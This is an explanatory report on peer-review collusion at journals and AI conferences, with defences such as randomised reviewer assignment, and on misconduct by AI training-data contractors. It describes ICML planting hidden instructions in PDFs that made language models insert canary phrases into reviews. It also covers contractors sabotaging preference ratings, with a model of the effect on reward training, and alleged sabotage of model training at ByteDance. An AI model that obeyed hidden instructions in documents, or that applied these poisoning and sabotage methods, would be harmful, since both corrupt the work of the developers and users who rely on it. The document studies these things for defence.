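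Such a check could have caught at least some of these papers before publication. A PubPeer commenter using the name "Desmococcus antarctica" had pointed out several in which a reviewer and an author had previously coauthored a paper. One of the reviewers had also edited the themed collection in which the article appeared. Retraction Watch's *Frontiers to retract 122 articles* reports that he did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

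Frontiers was more cautious in the retraction notices than in its announcement, saying it could not determine whether all of the authors, editors or reviewers knew of the misconduct or took part in it. The announcement's figure of 35 is therefore an estimate of the network's size, and no public finding establishes what each of the 35 did.

Printing the names made detection possible but evidently did not deter these reviewers, who knew their names would appear. They may have expected that nobody would look, and for about three years few people did.

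### Guest editors at a biology journal

Many journals invite an outside researcher, called a guest editor, to assemble a special issue on a single theme. Guest editors often choose the reviewers, as in the BMJ Group's case, but they are usually vetted less than permanent editors and may never work for the journal again. A journal that tracks its editors' records would have little data on a guest editor until most of the special issue had been published.

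Elsevier's *International Journal of Biological Macromolecules* retracted 120 papers from guest-edited special issues between June and August 2026, and Elsevier said one more would follow. The notices describe "systematic, coordinated, and widespread manipulation of the peer-review process". Most of the papers had appeared in 2024 and 2025. In 2025, Elsevier learned of possible manipulation in some special issues, and it then widened its investigation to more recent ones. It has since tightened its checks on guest editors, according to Retraction Watch's *Biology journal pulls 100+ articles and counting from special issues*.

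Elsevier has not said publicly how the scheme worked or which guest editors took part. One author who lost three papers said he was asking the journal for the details and the official reasons. Retraction Watch wrote to the corresponding authors on five papers by the researcher with the most retractions, and none replied.

The journal published nearly 5,000 articles in 2023 and more than 9,600 in 2024. Elsevier did not answer a question about the increase. To double its output in a year, a journal has to find many more editors and reviewers or give the existing ones more work, and either would make a bad guest editor harder to spot. Data vendors face the same pressure when a customer wants a large batch quickly.

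Fabian Wittmers, a postdoctoral researcher at Oregon State University, had been warning the journal about its papers since April 2025 and reported 352 of them. Only one was among the 120 that Elsevier retracted for manipulated peer review, and the journal retracted another 11 for other reasons. Elsevier may not have acted on the rest yet, but the small overlap also suggests that problems in a paper and problems in its handling are often separate. PLOS ONE's investigators also found their network without examining the papers' content. An audit of finished work could miss most of the examples that a corrupt reviewer had approved, especially if the work looked good.

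Special issues caused trouble on a much larger scale at Hindawi. The publisher retracted more than 10,000 papers between late 2022 and early 2024, and paused special issues in 2023 because of manipulated peer review.

### Collusion, negligence and innocent co-authorship

None of these investigations has published a message, payment record or confession that proves collusion. PLOS ONE found that authors, editors and reviewers had undisclosed ties, and Richardson and colleagues found that some editors handled one another's papers far more often than chance would explain. Both findings make cooperation very likely for the core group, but they don't show what its members agreed to do or who took part.

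Richardson, the lead researcher, has put the conclusion more strongly than the study did. The study refers to "potential collusion" when it compares the warning signs. In a blog post on the same day, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025), he wrote that editors "abuse their positions of authority to collude with authors". He was more guarded about motive in an interview with *Science*, saying that some editors might be taking bribes, but that colleagues might also have informal arrangements to help one another.

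More direct evidence comes from *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), which examined a Russian company that advertised places in the author lists of forthcoming papers. In some advertisements, the company openly reserved one place for the journal's editor. Of 21 papers traced to the company in MDPI journals, 20 had co-authors linked to the same Eastern European country, and some of those co-authors were editors or guest editors at MDPI journals. Giving an editor a place on a paper costs the company almost nothing and leaves no bank transfer to find.

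Brokers also guarantee acceptance. The Academic Research and Development Association, a business in Chennai, quoted Richardson between $250 and $500 to get an article published, less than a well-paid medical contributor can earn in a day of writing training data. Since 2018 the association has listed 188 journals on its website, replacing some after a major index dropped them. A broker can hardly promise acceptance unless somebody at the journal cooperates or the journal accepts nearly everything.

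Many of the editors may have been negligent rather than corrupt. Farooq said in his defence that he trusted the reviewers, as an overworked volunteer might well do, but that doesn't explain why he and the others in the group kept handling one another's submissions. Petersen found that the ten busiest PLOS ONE editors had overseen 3,366 papers between them, and suggested that people with such loads may stop judging quality carefully. Publishers can be negligent too. In a post that a reader copied into the comments at Retraction Watch, Tim Ziermans, a former associate editor at a Frontiers journal, complained that its system had made papers harder to reject than to accept. A data vendor would need to know whether a reviewer was corrupt or careless before deciding how to respond, but a poisoned example gets past both kinds of reviewer just as easily.

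Innocent co-authorship is even more common. Specialists in a small field have often written papers together and are also best able to judge one another's work. A commenter at Retraction Watch gave the example of gravitational-wave research, in which a single paper can have hundreds of authors. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 11% of papers handled by editors with industry ties had an author who had published with the editor within the previous four years. It found no such cases among editors without industry ties. The sample was small, and although the overlap shows that the editors had a conflict of interest, it doesn't show that they made a biased decision.

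Publishers disagree on what counts as a conflict of interest. Frontiers asks about joint work in the past two years, the Committee on Publication Ethics gives three years as an example, and PLOS uses five. An editor and an author who last published together four years ago would have a conflict at PLOS ONE but not at Frontiers. *Potential Editor–Author Conflicts of Interest* (Constrinus, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares these rules and stresses that a shared paper does not necessarily mean the decision was biased. It also notes that the editor named on an article may have given final approval without choosing the reviewers.

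Journals have responded very differently to similar facts. The *Geological Journal* published a correction declaring possible conflicts in almost 100 articles and retracted none of them. Another journal retracted 43 papers to which an editor had been added as an author during review. He had continued to handle most of them himself, and he blamed the journal's manager for still assigning them to him.

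Bočina, Mijatović and Marušić (2026), in *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest*, found 748 retractions that cited a conflict of interest, including 180 by PLOS and 134 by Frontiers. The conflict was the only stated reason in just 32. Most of the others also cited doubts about the peer review, so journals seem to retract when an undisclosed tie comes with further evidence that something went wrong. The median delay between publication and retraction was 948 days. The notices rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to tell whether someone had concealed the tie or merely failed to declare it.

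## Reviewer collusion at computer science conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, some of which are so large that software has to assign the reviewers. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations counted 19,525 valid submissions and 18,054 reviewers (ICLR, 2026). A group that can influence the information the software uses could therefore review its own members' papers without the help of a friendly editor, which the network at PLOS ONE needed.

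### How bids affect the assignment

Conferences recruit many reviewers from among the authors, so a reviewer often has their own paper under review at the same time. Before papers are assigned, reviewers look through the titles and abstracts and mark the papers they would like to review, which is called bidding. Xing and Brian point out in *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) that reviewers give up nothing by bidding and that the conference can't test whether their interest is genuine. Assignment software also compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and rates their similarity, usually from 0 to 1.

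The software then combines the bid and the text similarity into one score for every pair of reviewer and paper. The experiments in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) use a formula adapted from the one that NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used in 2016. The score is half the text similarity, and a bid doubles it. A reviewer who has a similarity of 0.8 with a paper and doesn't bid therefore scores 0.4. A less qualified reviewer who has a similarity of 0.5 and does bid scores 0.5 and ranks higher.

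Finally, the software looks for the set of assignments with the highest total score. Each paper must get a fixed number of reviewers, often three, and no reviewer may get more than a set number of papers, often six. The software leaves out any reviewer-paper pair with a declared conflict of interest.

*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a single dishonest bidder could gain. The study added simulated bids to the text similarities from ICLR 2018, which had 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. One reviewer bid for a target paper and against all the others. For the reviewer whose past work was the eighth closest to the paper, bidding this way raised the chance of being assigned it from zero to 100%. Even the hundredth closest reviewer succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Members of a collusion ring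 should find it easier, because people in the same field already rank high for one another's papers.

### Proved and alleged cases

The computer scientist Michael Littman brought collusion rings to wide attention in 2021 with an article in Communications of the ACM. It describes a ring at an unnamed artificial intelligence conference. The members told one another the titles of their papers, although authors are supposed to be anonymous to reviewers. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid to review the papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, then wrote very positive reviews. Some colluders sent threatening e-mails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered.

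Littman had not investigated the ring himself. He relied on the program chairs, the researchers in charge of the conference, who had spent "countless hours" on their analysis. They had not made the details public, so outsiders cannot check their conclusions, but Littman had helped to organise several large conferences and saw no reason to doubt them. He also wrote that a junior researcher in computer architecture may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible ring, and he hoped the article would help others whom senior colleagues had trapped in collusion.

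Collusion is tempting partly because review results are unpredictable. The conferences Littman described accept 15% to 25% of submissions. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected almost 60% of what the other had accepted. One enthusiastic reviewer could easily change a decision that close to chance, and an undeserved acceptance would look like luck.

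Investigators eventually proved more about the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the two societies behind the conference, received complaints in June 2019, but its staff found no tangible evidence. A separate committee from the conference's leadership interviewed reviewers, heard no direct reports of improper behaviour and closed its inquiry in December. A month later, an anonymous blogger published confidential submission details, reviewer comments and author names. A witness whom the first inquiry had not interviewed also came forward.

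ACM then hired lawyers and forensic investigators, who spent more than 800 hours between March and September 2020 contacting about 75 members of the program committee, interviewing roughly 20 people in depth and examining several devices. According to ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021), they established by "clear and convincing evidence" that several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores, and had colluded to support a submission by asking others to draft messages for the conference's review system. They established to the same standard that one author had forced a co-author to go ahead with a paper despite the co-author's repeated doubts about its results. The investigators also came across breaches of reviewer confidentiality at two other architecture conferences.

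ACM saw signs of further wrongdoing and suspected that some people had not been fully candid, but it could not link that evidence firmly enough to individuals. Its penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban on publishing and reviewing, and it named nobody. Its findings do not include rigged bidding, so the case is good evidence that reviewers at a leading conference colluded, but not that they manipulated which papers they were assigned. As evidence of such manipulation, Jecmen and colleagues quote a second-hand report that investigators in another ACM research community had caught committee members and authors bidding on one another's papers.

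Staff at OpenReview, a nonprofit whose software most of the top AI conferences use, found 94 reviewer profiles with false identities in investigations in early 2024 and April 2025. Typically, a researcher signed up under another scientist's name and publication record, then tried to get assigned to review their own papers. In *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review*, Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) also describe a version in which two researchers collude to review each other's papers, but they do not say how many of the 94 profiles were used this way.

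All 94 profiles had a confirmed e-mail address, 92 of them from reputable universities. The number of people behind the profiles is smaller, but unknown, because some researchers had created several. In many cases, the university let members and visitors create extra addresses, and the impostor had chosen one resembling somebody else's name. Springer began using institutional addresses in 2015 as a defence against fake reviewers, and these cases suggest that this defence has become much weaker.

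In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 ICLR papers. ICLR learned almost immediately of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and its investigation found outsiders harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. The organisers froze the discussion, restored every review to its state before the discussion period and gave each paper a new area chair, the senior reviewer who recommends a decision. In March 2026, ICLR said that it had investigated every reported case, banned the offenders and rejected their papers, but it did not say how many people it had banned. The speed of the attempts suggests that anonymity had deterred some people, though reviewers were probably also quicker to report approaches after the leak.

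In the newest allegations, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *CABAL* that AAAI, another large AI conference, saw evidence that reviewers were coordinating bids outside its system for the 2027 meeting. As they describe it, the evidence suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. AAAI responded by forbidding assignments in which two people review each other's papers, a precaution it had also taken in 2021. It also planned to audit the remaining cases and threatened violators with rejection or bans of several years.

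### Deals between strangers

Xing and Brian found people advertising for partners in public posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. The posts name a conference and propose that each person bid to review the other's paper and, if assigned it, give it a high score. The researchers paraphrased three threads and removed the conferences' names, so readers can't trace the posts or learn whether any of the deals went through.

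Xing and Brian argue that these deals survive because authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines come round every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their word. Without these conditions, a selfish colluder would review the partner's paper honestly, because a flattering review takes effort, risks punishment, and does nothing for the colluder's own paper, which depends on the partner's review. The partner could foresee this and would have no reason to co-operate either, however valuable a publication is. Data contributors working for a single sponsor would not need to trust each other in this way, because the sponsor could pay them.

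In Xing and Brian's simulated conference, a two-person deal raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion pushed out 70 honest papers, yet the average quality of the accepted papers hardly changed. An AI developer who checked only the average quality of a batch of training data could miss collusion in the same way.

### Randomised assignment

The 2020 study by Jecmen and colleagues proposes a defence that doesn't require identifying the colluders. Ordinary assignment software always gives a paper to the best-scoring reviewers, so a colluder with a high enough score is certain to get it. The study's method limits the probability that any given reviewer gets any given paper, then draws the assignment at random.

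Let *S*(r, p) be the score of reviewer r for paper p, and *F*(r, p) the probability that r will review p. The organisers choose a cap, *Q*(r, p), for each pair. The software then finds the probabilities that make the expected total score, the sum of *S*(r, p) × *F*(r, p) over all pairs, as large as possible under three conditions:

- each *F*(r, p) is between 0 and *Q*(r, p);
- each reviewer's probabilities add up to no more than the maximum number of papers per reviewer;
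- each paper's probabilities add up to exactly the number of reviewers it needs.

Without the caps, this is the ordinary assignment problem, and its best solution gives every pair a probability of 0 or 1. Suppose a paper needs three reviewers and has six candidates, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the top candidate is a colluder who has bid dishonestly. The ordinary method picks the top three, for a total score of 2.4, so the colluder is certain to be assigned. If each candidate's probability is capped at 50%, all six must have a 50% chance for the probabilities to add up to three. The expected total score falls to 1.95, and no bid can improve the colluder's odds.

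Tossing a coin for each pair would leave some papers with five reviewers and others with none, so the software shifts probability around closed loops of reviewers and papers. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of getting each of two papers, and each paper needs one of them. If the software raises Ann's chance of getting the first paper, it must lower Bob's, then raise Bob's chance of getting the second and lower Ann's. It picks the direction of the shift at random, with the odds set so that every pair keeps its original probability on average, and keeps shifting until at least one probability in the loop reaches 0 or 1. It repeats this until every probability is 0 or 1.

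With a 50% cap on every pair, the method lost 9.2% of the best possible total score on the ICLR 2018 data. The toy example loses twice as much because its scores fall steeply after the third candidate. This score is the software's own measure of fit, and Jecmen and colleagues did not test whether the reviews would get worse. The simulated dishonest bidder could previously guarantee getting the target paper from eighth place but now succeeded at most half the time. Bidders from distant fields did very slightly better than before because the method draws on a longer list of reviewers, but their chances remained well below the cap.

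A colluder who succeeds half the time can still do a lot of harm. If two people agree to review each other's papers and the draws are independent, there is a 25% chance that both get the assignment they want and a 75% chance that at least one does. Someone who tries at three conferences has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A lower cap on the chance of assigning any reviewer to a given paper would help, but it requires more reviewers. With a cap of 10%, a paper that needs three reviewers must have at least 30 eligible ones, and the method had no solution for a conference with only 24. A data vendor with few specialists in a subject would have the same problem.

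The cap also applies to each reviewer's chance of getting a paper, not to a group's combined chance. Two accomplices with a 50% chance each would fill an average of one of a paper's three places, and six could fill all of them. Jecmen and colleagues therefore added a rule that no two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, may review the same paper. With random groups of 15, the rule caused no further loss in match quality. With nearly all the reviewers divided into three huge groups, the method still kept 99.1% of its score without the rule. But organisers can apply the rule only to ties they know about, and strangers who met in a chat group have no such ties. Assigning reviewers also becomes too hard to do efficiently in general if the rule must cover any set of suspicious pairs of reviewers instead of separate groups.

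Xing and Brian identify a further benefit of random assignment. A colluder whose partner doesn't get the paper can't tell whether the partner bid and lost or never bid. That makes it harder to punish people who break a deal, and the deals depend on the threat of punishment. The argument comes from a model and has not been tested on real colluders.

Some conferences have added randomness to their reviewer assignments, according to Shah and colleagues, who still want stronger protection. Nobody can measure how much collusion this has prevented at a real conference, because nobody knows who was colluding. It also offers no protection against a dishonest reviewer who has already been assigned the paper.

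### Looking for rings in the bids

Detecting collusion rings would let organisers punish the guilty without changing honest reviewers' assignments. The 2024 study by Jecmen and colleagues tested whether existing methods could find a ring using only bids and author lists, the data with which real investigations often begin.

There are no public data on how real rings bid, so the researchers planted artificial rings in two sets of bids assumed to be honest. The first came from AAMAS 2021, a conference on autonomous agents, and had 526 papers and 596 reviewers. The bids were real, but the researchers had to reconstruct who had written which paper. The second, S2ORC, had 2,446 real papers and 2,483 real researchers, with artificial bids that resembled those at NeurIPS 2016. For each size and strength of ring, the researchers chose members at random, added bids by members on one another's papers,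 and repeated the test 50 times.

They first drew a map of the bids, with an arrow from one reviewer to another whenever the first had bid on a paper by the second. A ring of ten has 90 possible arrows between its members, and if everyone bids on everyone else's papers, all 90 are present. The detection methods look for groups with suspiciously many arrows, but differ in what they count as suspicious:

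- Densest-subgraph discovery looks for the group with the most arrows per member. It performed very poorly because it kept returning far too many people.
- Optimal quasi-clique discovery compares a group's arrows with the number it would have if each possible arrow were present one time in three.
- TellTail compares them with the number that would arise if the same arrows were rearranged at random. It had previously found fake followers on Twitter.

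A second round of tests used a map that showed reviewers and papers separately. The methods tested included Fraudar, which finds fake product reviews, and a version of the quasi-clique method that the researchers had adapted to conferences.

The researchers scored each method by overlap, the number of people on both its list and the true list of colluders, divided by the number on at least one of the lists. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best method averaged an overlap of only 31%. A method would get that score if it flagged five of the ten colluders and six innocent people. The average could also come from finding the whole ring in some trials and nothing in others. Some methods reliably detected the largest and most blatant rings.

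In the most successful cases, undetected rings could still have 30% of their papers reviewed by fellow members in the AAMAS data and 24% in S2ORC. The share of members who had at least one paper go to an accomplice was 54% in AAMAS and 35% in S2ORC.

The main difficulty in detecting collusion is that honest specialists also bid on one another's papers. S2ORC contained many groups of four innocent reviewers who had each bid on every paper by the other three. No method that looks only at the bids within a group could distinguish these groups from a ring of four colluders. Innocent co-authorship caused the same problem in the journal cases. Jecmen and colleagues warn that a false accusation could ruin a career, and they want organisers to investigate by hand before acting on any match.

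Their results are limited because some honest reviewers with unusual habits may have withheld their bids from the AAMAS data, and because the study deliberately ignored other evidence, such as text similarity and past co-authorship. But later simulations also found that bids are weak evidence of collusion. Zhou and colleagues had language models play 140 reviewers in a conference with 100 invented papers. Collusive bidding more than doubled colluders' access to their target papers, and the colluders scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did, but the bids gave only limited evidence of the collusion. In Xing and Brian's simulation, no detector scored above 0.322 against the most careful colluders, on a measure where 1 means finding every colluder and accusing nobody else.

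Review scores may be more informative. In *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026) remove all the reviews by a suspected group and work out which papers the conference would then have accepted. The group is suspicious if far fewer of its own papers would be accepted than when they remove the reviews by a random group of the same size. If four of 999 random groups have an effect at least as large, the probability of such a result by chance is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.5%. They run similar tests for whether the group marked down its competitors and whether reviewers disagreed unusually about its papers.

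Rabinovitz and colleagues report high sensitivity with few false alarms, but they too planted the rings themselves, in data from ICLR 2021. The data did not identify the reviewers, so they had to invent the links between reviewers and papers. Comparing the rings with random groups is also a lenient test, because reviewers picked at random seldom review one another's papers, while honest specialists often do and may sincerely like them. The method also needs finished reviews and requires most reviewers to be honest.

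### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

Organisers have had more success against a simpler offence, the use of language models by reviewers who had agreed not to use them. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on language models. Policy A banned reviewers from using them, while Policy B let reviewers use them to help understand papers and polish reviews. Reviewers said which policy they wanted to follow, and authors said whether their papers required Policy A, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy.

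The conference's own statement, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), explains how the organisers checked. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, hidden from human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

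The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted those reviews. Fifty-one people had more than half of their reviews flagged, and the organisers removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

Choosing the phrases at random protected honest reviewers. There are about 14 billion ways to pick two phrases from 170,000, so a reviewer would rarely use a paper's own pair by accident. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews under Policy A at one in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was pointing it out. Some of the reviewers later wrote to the organisers and admitted the violation.

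ICML did not use general detectors of AI-written text, which rely on writing style and make far more mistakes. ICLR ran two of them on its reviews that year but did not trust their accuracy, so it only told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs treated these flags as one sign of a poor review. ICML had much stronger evidence, so it could punish people directly.

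The 795 reviews are a minimum. In tests before the deadline, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so the method missed even some reviewers who pasted in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless cases. It still caught hundreds of people, although it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It cannot detect a colluder who reads a friend's paper and writes the flattering review personally.

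Authors must nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer" for each paper they submit to ICML, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. Of the 506 people caught, 398 held that role, and ICML rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions. Their co-authors lost those papers too, whether or not they knew how the reviews had been written. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to punish collusion by rejecting every paper by an offending author and giving violators' names to other conferences and journals that ask for them.

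## Misconduct found among AI training-data contractors

The best-documented misconduct among the people who produce AI training data is using chatbots after agreeing not to. ICML's organisers caught 506 reviewers doing the same. There is much less evidence of deliberate sabotage of training data.

### Contributors who hand the work to a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three people who worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, a project can include more than 10,000 contributors. Two of the three people said others had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened all the time and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. That is one person's impression, and Cox gives no count.

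Some contractors judge ChatGPT's replies to real users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one such project, in which hundreds of contributors read a user's message, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. They pick tasks from a dashboard but see the message only after opening a task. A saboteur who wanted a particular subject would therefore have to open tasks until it came up, which would be easy only if the system let contributors return tasks.

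Reviewers look for signs that a chatbot did the work, such as repetitive wording, too many dashes or other punctuation typical of AI writing, and very fast completion. They are told to judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue, and never to tell a contributor what aroused suspicion, because that would help people hide their chatbot use. This secrecy also makes it hard for wrongly accused contributors to defend themselves.

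The instructions forbid GPTZero and every other AI detector as unreliable. On a large project, even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of human work would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 honest tasks. Reviewers may not use AI either, including Grammarly and translation tools, so they rely on their own judgement and one another's. One contributor told Cox that people often post an example in a Slack channel and ask whether it is AI, and that the answer is usually yes. Their agreement doesn't confirm that AI wrote the example.

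Fast completion is an especially doubtful clue to cheating, because an honest worker afraid of losing the job can leave much the same time record as a cheat. A television writer called Chris told 凤凰网 that he switched off the monitoring software while he read task instructions, so that he would appear to work faster. When he exceeded the time limit, he stopped the timer and kept working without pay. The retail specialist who secretly consulted chatbots had also switched the software off.

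Two of the contributors Cox interviewed had worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes people from a project as soon as it confirms they used AI. In the statement Cox published, Mercor did not say how many people it had removed, whether they could join another project, or what it did with the work they had submitted. The last point matters most to a developer, because removing a contributor does not remove the examples they already delivered.

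One contributor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. Training on AI-generated text can make a model worse, but nothing in this account suggests that the contributor wanted to harm the model.

The reviewers' checklist also does little to stop poisoning. It helps them judge who or what wrote an example, but a qualified doctor could write a poisoned example without help. A reviewer looking for chatbot prose could approve a doctor's own answer that contains the wrong dose.

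### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

An earlier, much cruder case involved "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme in which specialists in the relevant fields were supposed to produce training data for Google. The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme in 2025. According to Landymore's account of Inc.'s investigation in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and explanations of reasoning that ChatGPT had written.

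The spam got through partly because Scale AI had not verified who was doing the work. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work at Scale's platform Remotasks told Inc. that customers sometimes required people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. Scale also had too few staff to track down the spammers. The manager recalled that the department that assigned contributors put 800 spammers on one team, where they spammed every task. Many were paid, and some of those caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's real location.

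Scale AI tried to exclude contributors from countries including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would have shut out honest people there too. Supervisors were also advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, though the OpenAI projects later banned detectors like it.

Scale AI told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had clear safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The documents and the former workers describe spam entering the programme and contributors getting paid for it. Scale's answer is partly compatible with this because it concerns what Google received, and a later filter could have removed most of the spam. Landymore wonders how much ended up in Google's models but offers no measurement, and the amount could not be determined from the leaked memos or the manager's memories.

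The case is evidence of what happens when a project grows faster than its capacity to review work. Gibberish is easy to recognise, yet reviewers could not keep up with it. A subtle error in a specialist's answer takes far longer to find, and a team overwhelmed by spam would have little time to look for one. The case is a poor guide to how easily a spammer could get in today, because it is more than two years old and Scale's platform Outlier has since required identity documents.

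Scale AI kept records of suspected misconduct. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that a Business Insider investigation found 85 of the company's project documents open to anyone with the link. They included lists of contributors marked as "cheating" and others who had been "mistakenly banned". Some of the files were editable. Without submitting any examples, a person who could change a project's instructions could alter the work of every honest contributor who followed them.

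### The contributor who chose the worst answers

Cox also spoke to a fourth contributor, who had worked on models for several AI companies. This person said they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They had felt guilty at first about doing this kind of work.

The most direct public evidence of a paid contributor trying to damage a model is one anonymous statement reported by Cox. Cox does not identify the projects or describe any examination of the contributor's choices. The contributor did not mention accomplices or a particular behaviour they hoped to plant. One saboteur among four interviewees is also no basis for estimating how common sabotage is, because Cox had invited contributors to get in touch, and people with something to confess may be more likely to respond.

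The contributor doubted that their choices made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That doubt seems reasonable under the standard formula for reward models. The table shows what happens if everyone rates equally often, honest raters prefer the better of two answers 88.1% of the time (equivalent to a two-point lead in the reward model's scores), and saboteurs always choose the worse one.

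| Raters | Saboteurs | Share of choices for the better answer | Its lead after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 88.1% | 2.00 points |
| 300 | 1 | 87.8% | 1.97 points |
| 300 | 30 | 79.3% | 1.34 points |
| 4 | 1 | 66.1% | 0.67 points |

One saboteur among 300 barely changes the score. Even with 30, the better answer would stay ahead, though the model would learn the preference less strongly. The last row is more worrying because a specialist subject may have only a few qualified raters, and one of them can do a lot of damage alone. The calculation also assumes that saboteurs choose badly in every case. Someone who did so only when a certain drug or phrase appeared would meet less opposition, because honest raters might seldom see such cases.

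### The ByteDance intern

The most similar case involving an employee is that of Keyu Tian, a Peking University student who interned at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. In an internal notice that November, it accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack a research team's model training because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Company insiders told the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) that he had repeatedly denied it and blamed another intern, and that this helped persuade ByteDance to sue.

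ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance said the interference had not affected its official projects. Fortune (2024) reported that social media posts had put the damage at up to $10 million, but ByteDance called the circulating figures greatly exaggerated.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, which had seen the ruling. The award was about 6% of the damages ByteDance had sought. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). By then Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up valued at $200 million.

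Tian now admits to interfering but disputes the scale. In a podcast that October, he said he had stopped another intern's programs about five times over ten days, using code GPT wrote for him. He said the other intern had been monopolising the team's processors and halting colleagues' work, and that complaints to a manager had achieved nothing.

Former colleagues published a very different account the same afternoon. They alleged that he had sabotaged several projects over nearly five months, from March until they caught him on 30 July. According to 虎嗅网, they said his personal directory contained scripts that reversed the optimiser, the part of a training program that corrects the model's errors, and others that froze communication between machines at rare, random moments. Some scripts allegedly made the sabotage look like hardware trouble and falsified file times to hinder an audit. They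 also argued that the first project affected had used fewer than 100 processors, at a time when there was no monopoly to protest against.

虎嗅网 cautions that these are one side's allegations and that Tian had not publicly answered them in detail. 凤凰网 checked the backgrounds of three people who signed the document and found that they had been interns at ByteDance. They therefore probably worked there at the relevant time, but this does not confirm what they say he did. The award for breach of contract also does not establish how long the interference lasted.

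Nobody in this case found poisoned training examples of the kind a data contributor could submit. Tian had access to his colleagues' computing systems, which a doctor writing answers for Mercor would not have. His interference also made training jobs stop or hang, which people notice, whereas a model can train normally on poisoned examples. The case does show that a gifted insider with a grievance may act on it, since even by his own account Tian deliberately disrupted a colleague's work. If his former colleagues are right, even the failing jobs looked like technical faults for months.

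### Grievances and motives

Sudden stoppages add to contributors' anger over falling pay and shorter deadlines. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, was told for five weeks that her Mercor project was about to restart. When it did, she had to meet more requirements in less time. Katya said colleagues dropped everything to descend on new tasks "like piranhas" before the work ran out, then politely asked supervisors for more hours and mentioned their rent.

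Many also think they are helping to eliminate their own professions. Chris had lost regular television work and later discovered that the production company was drafting episodes with ChatGPT. He then took a job writing an entire science-fiction script for a large AI company. Katya told 凤凰网 that she had lost her work to ChatGPT and was now being asked to train a model to do that work in the worst way imaginable.

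*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the trade union CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers. It found that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. These workers earned a median of $15 an hour, far less than most doctors or lawyers who do this work, so the percentages may not apply to credentialed experts. But Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes specialists earning $150 an hour or more whose jobs are just as precarious.

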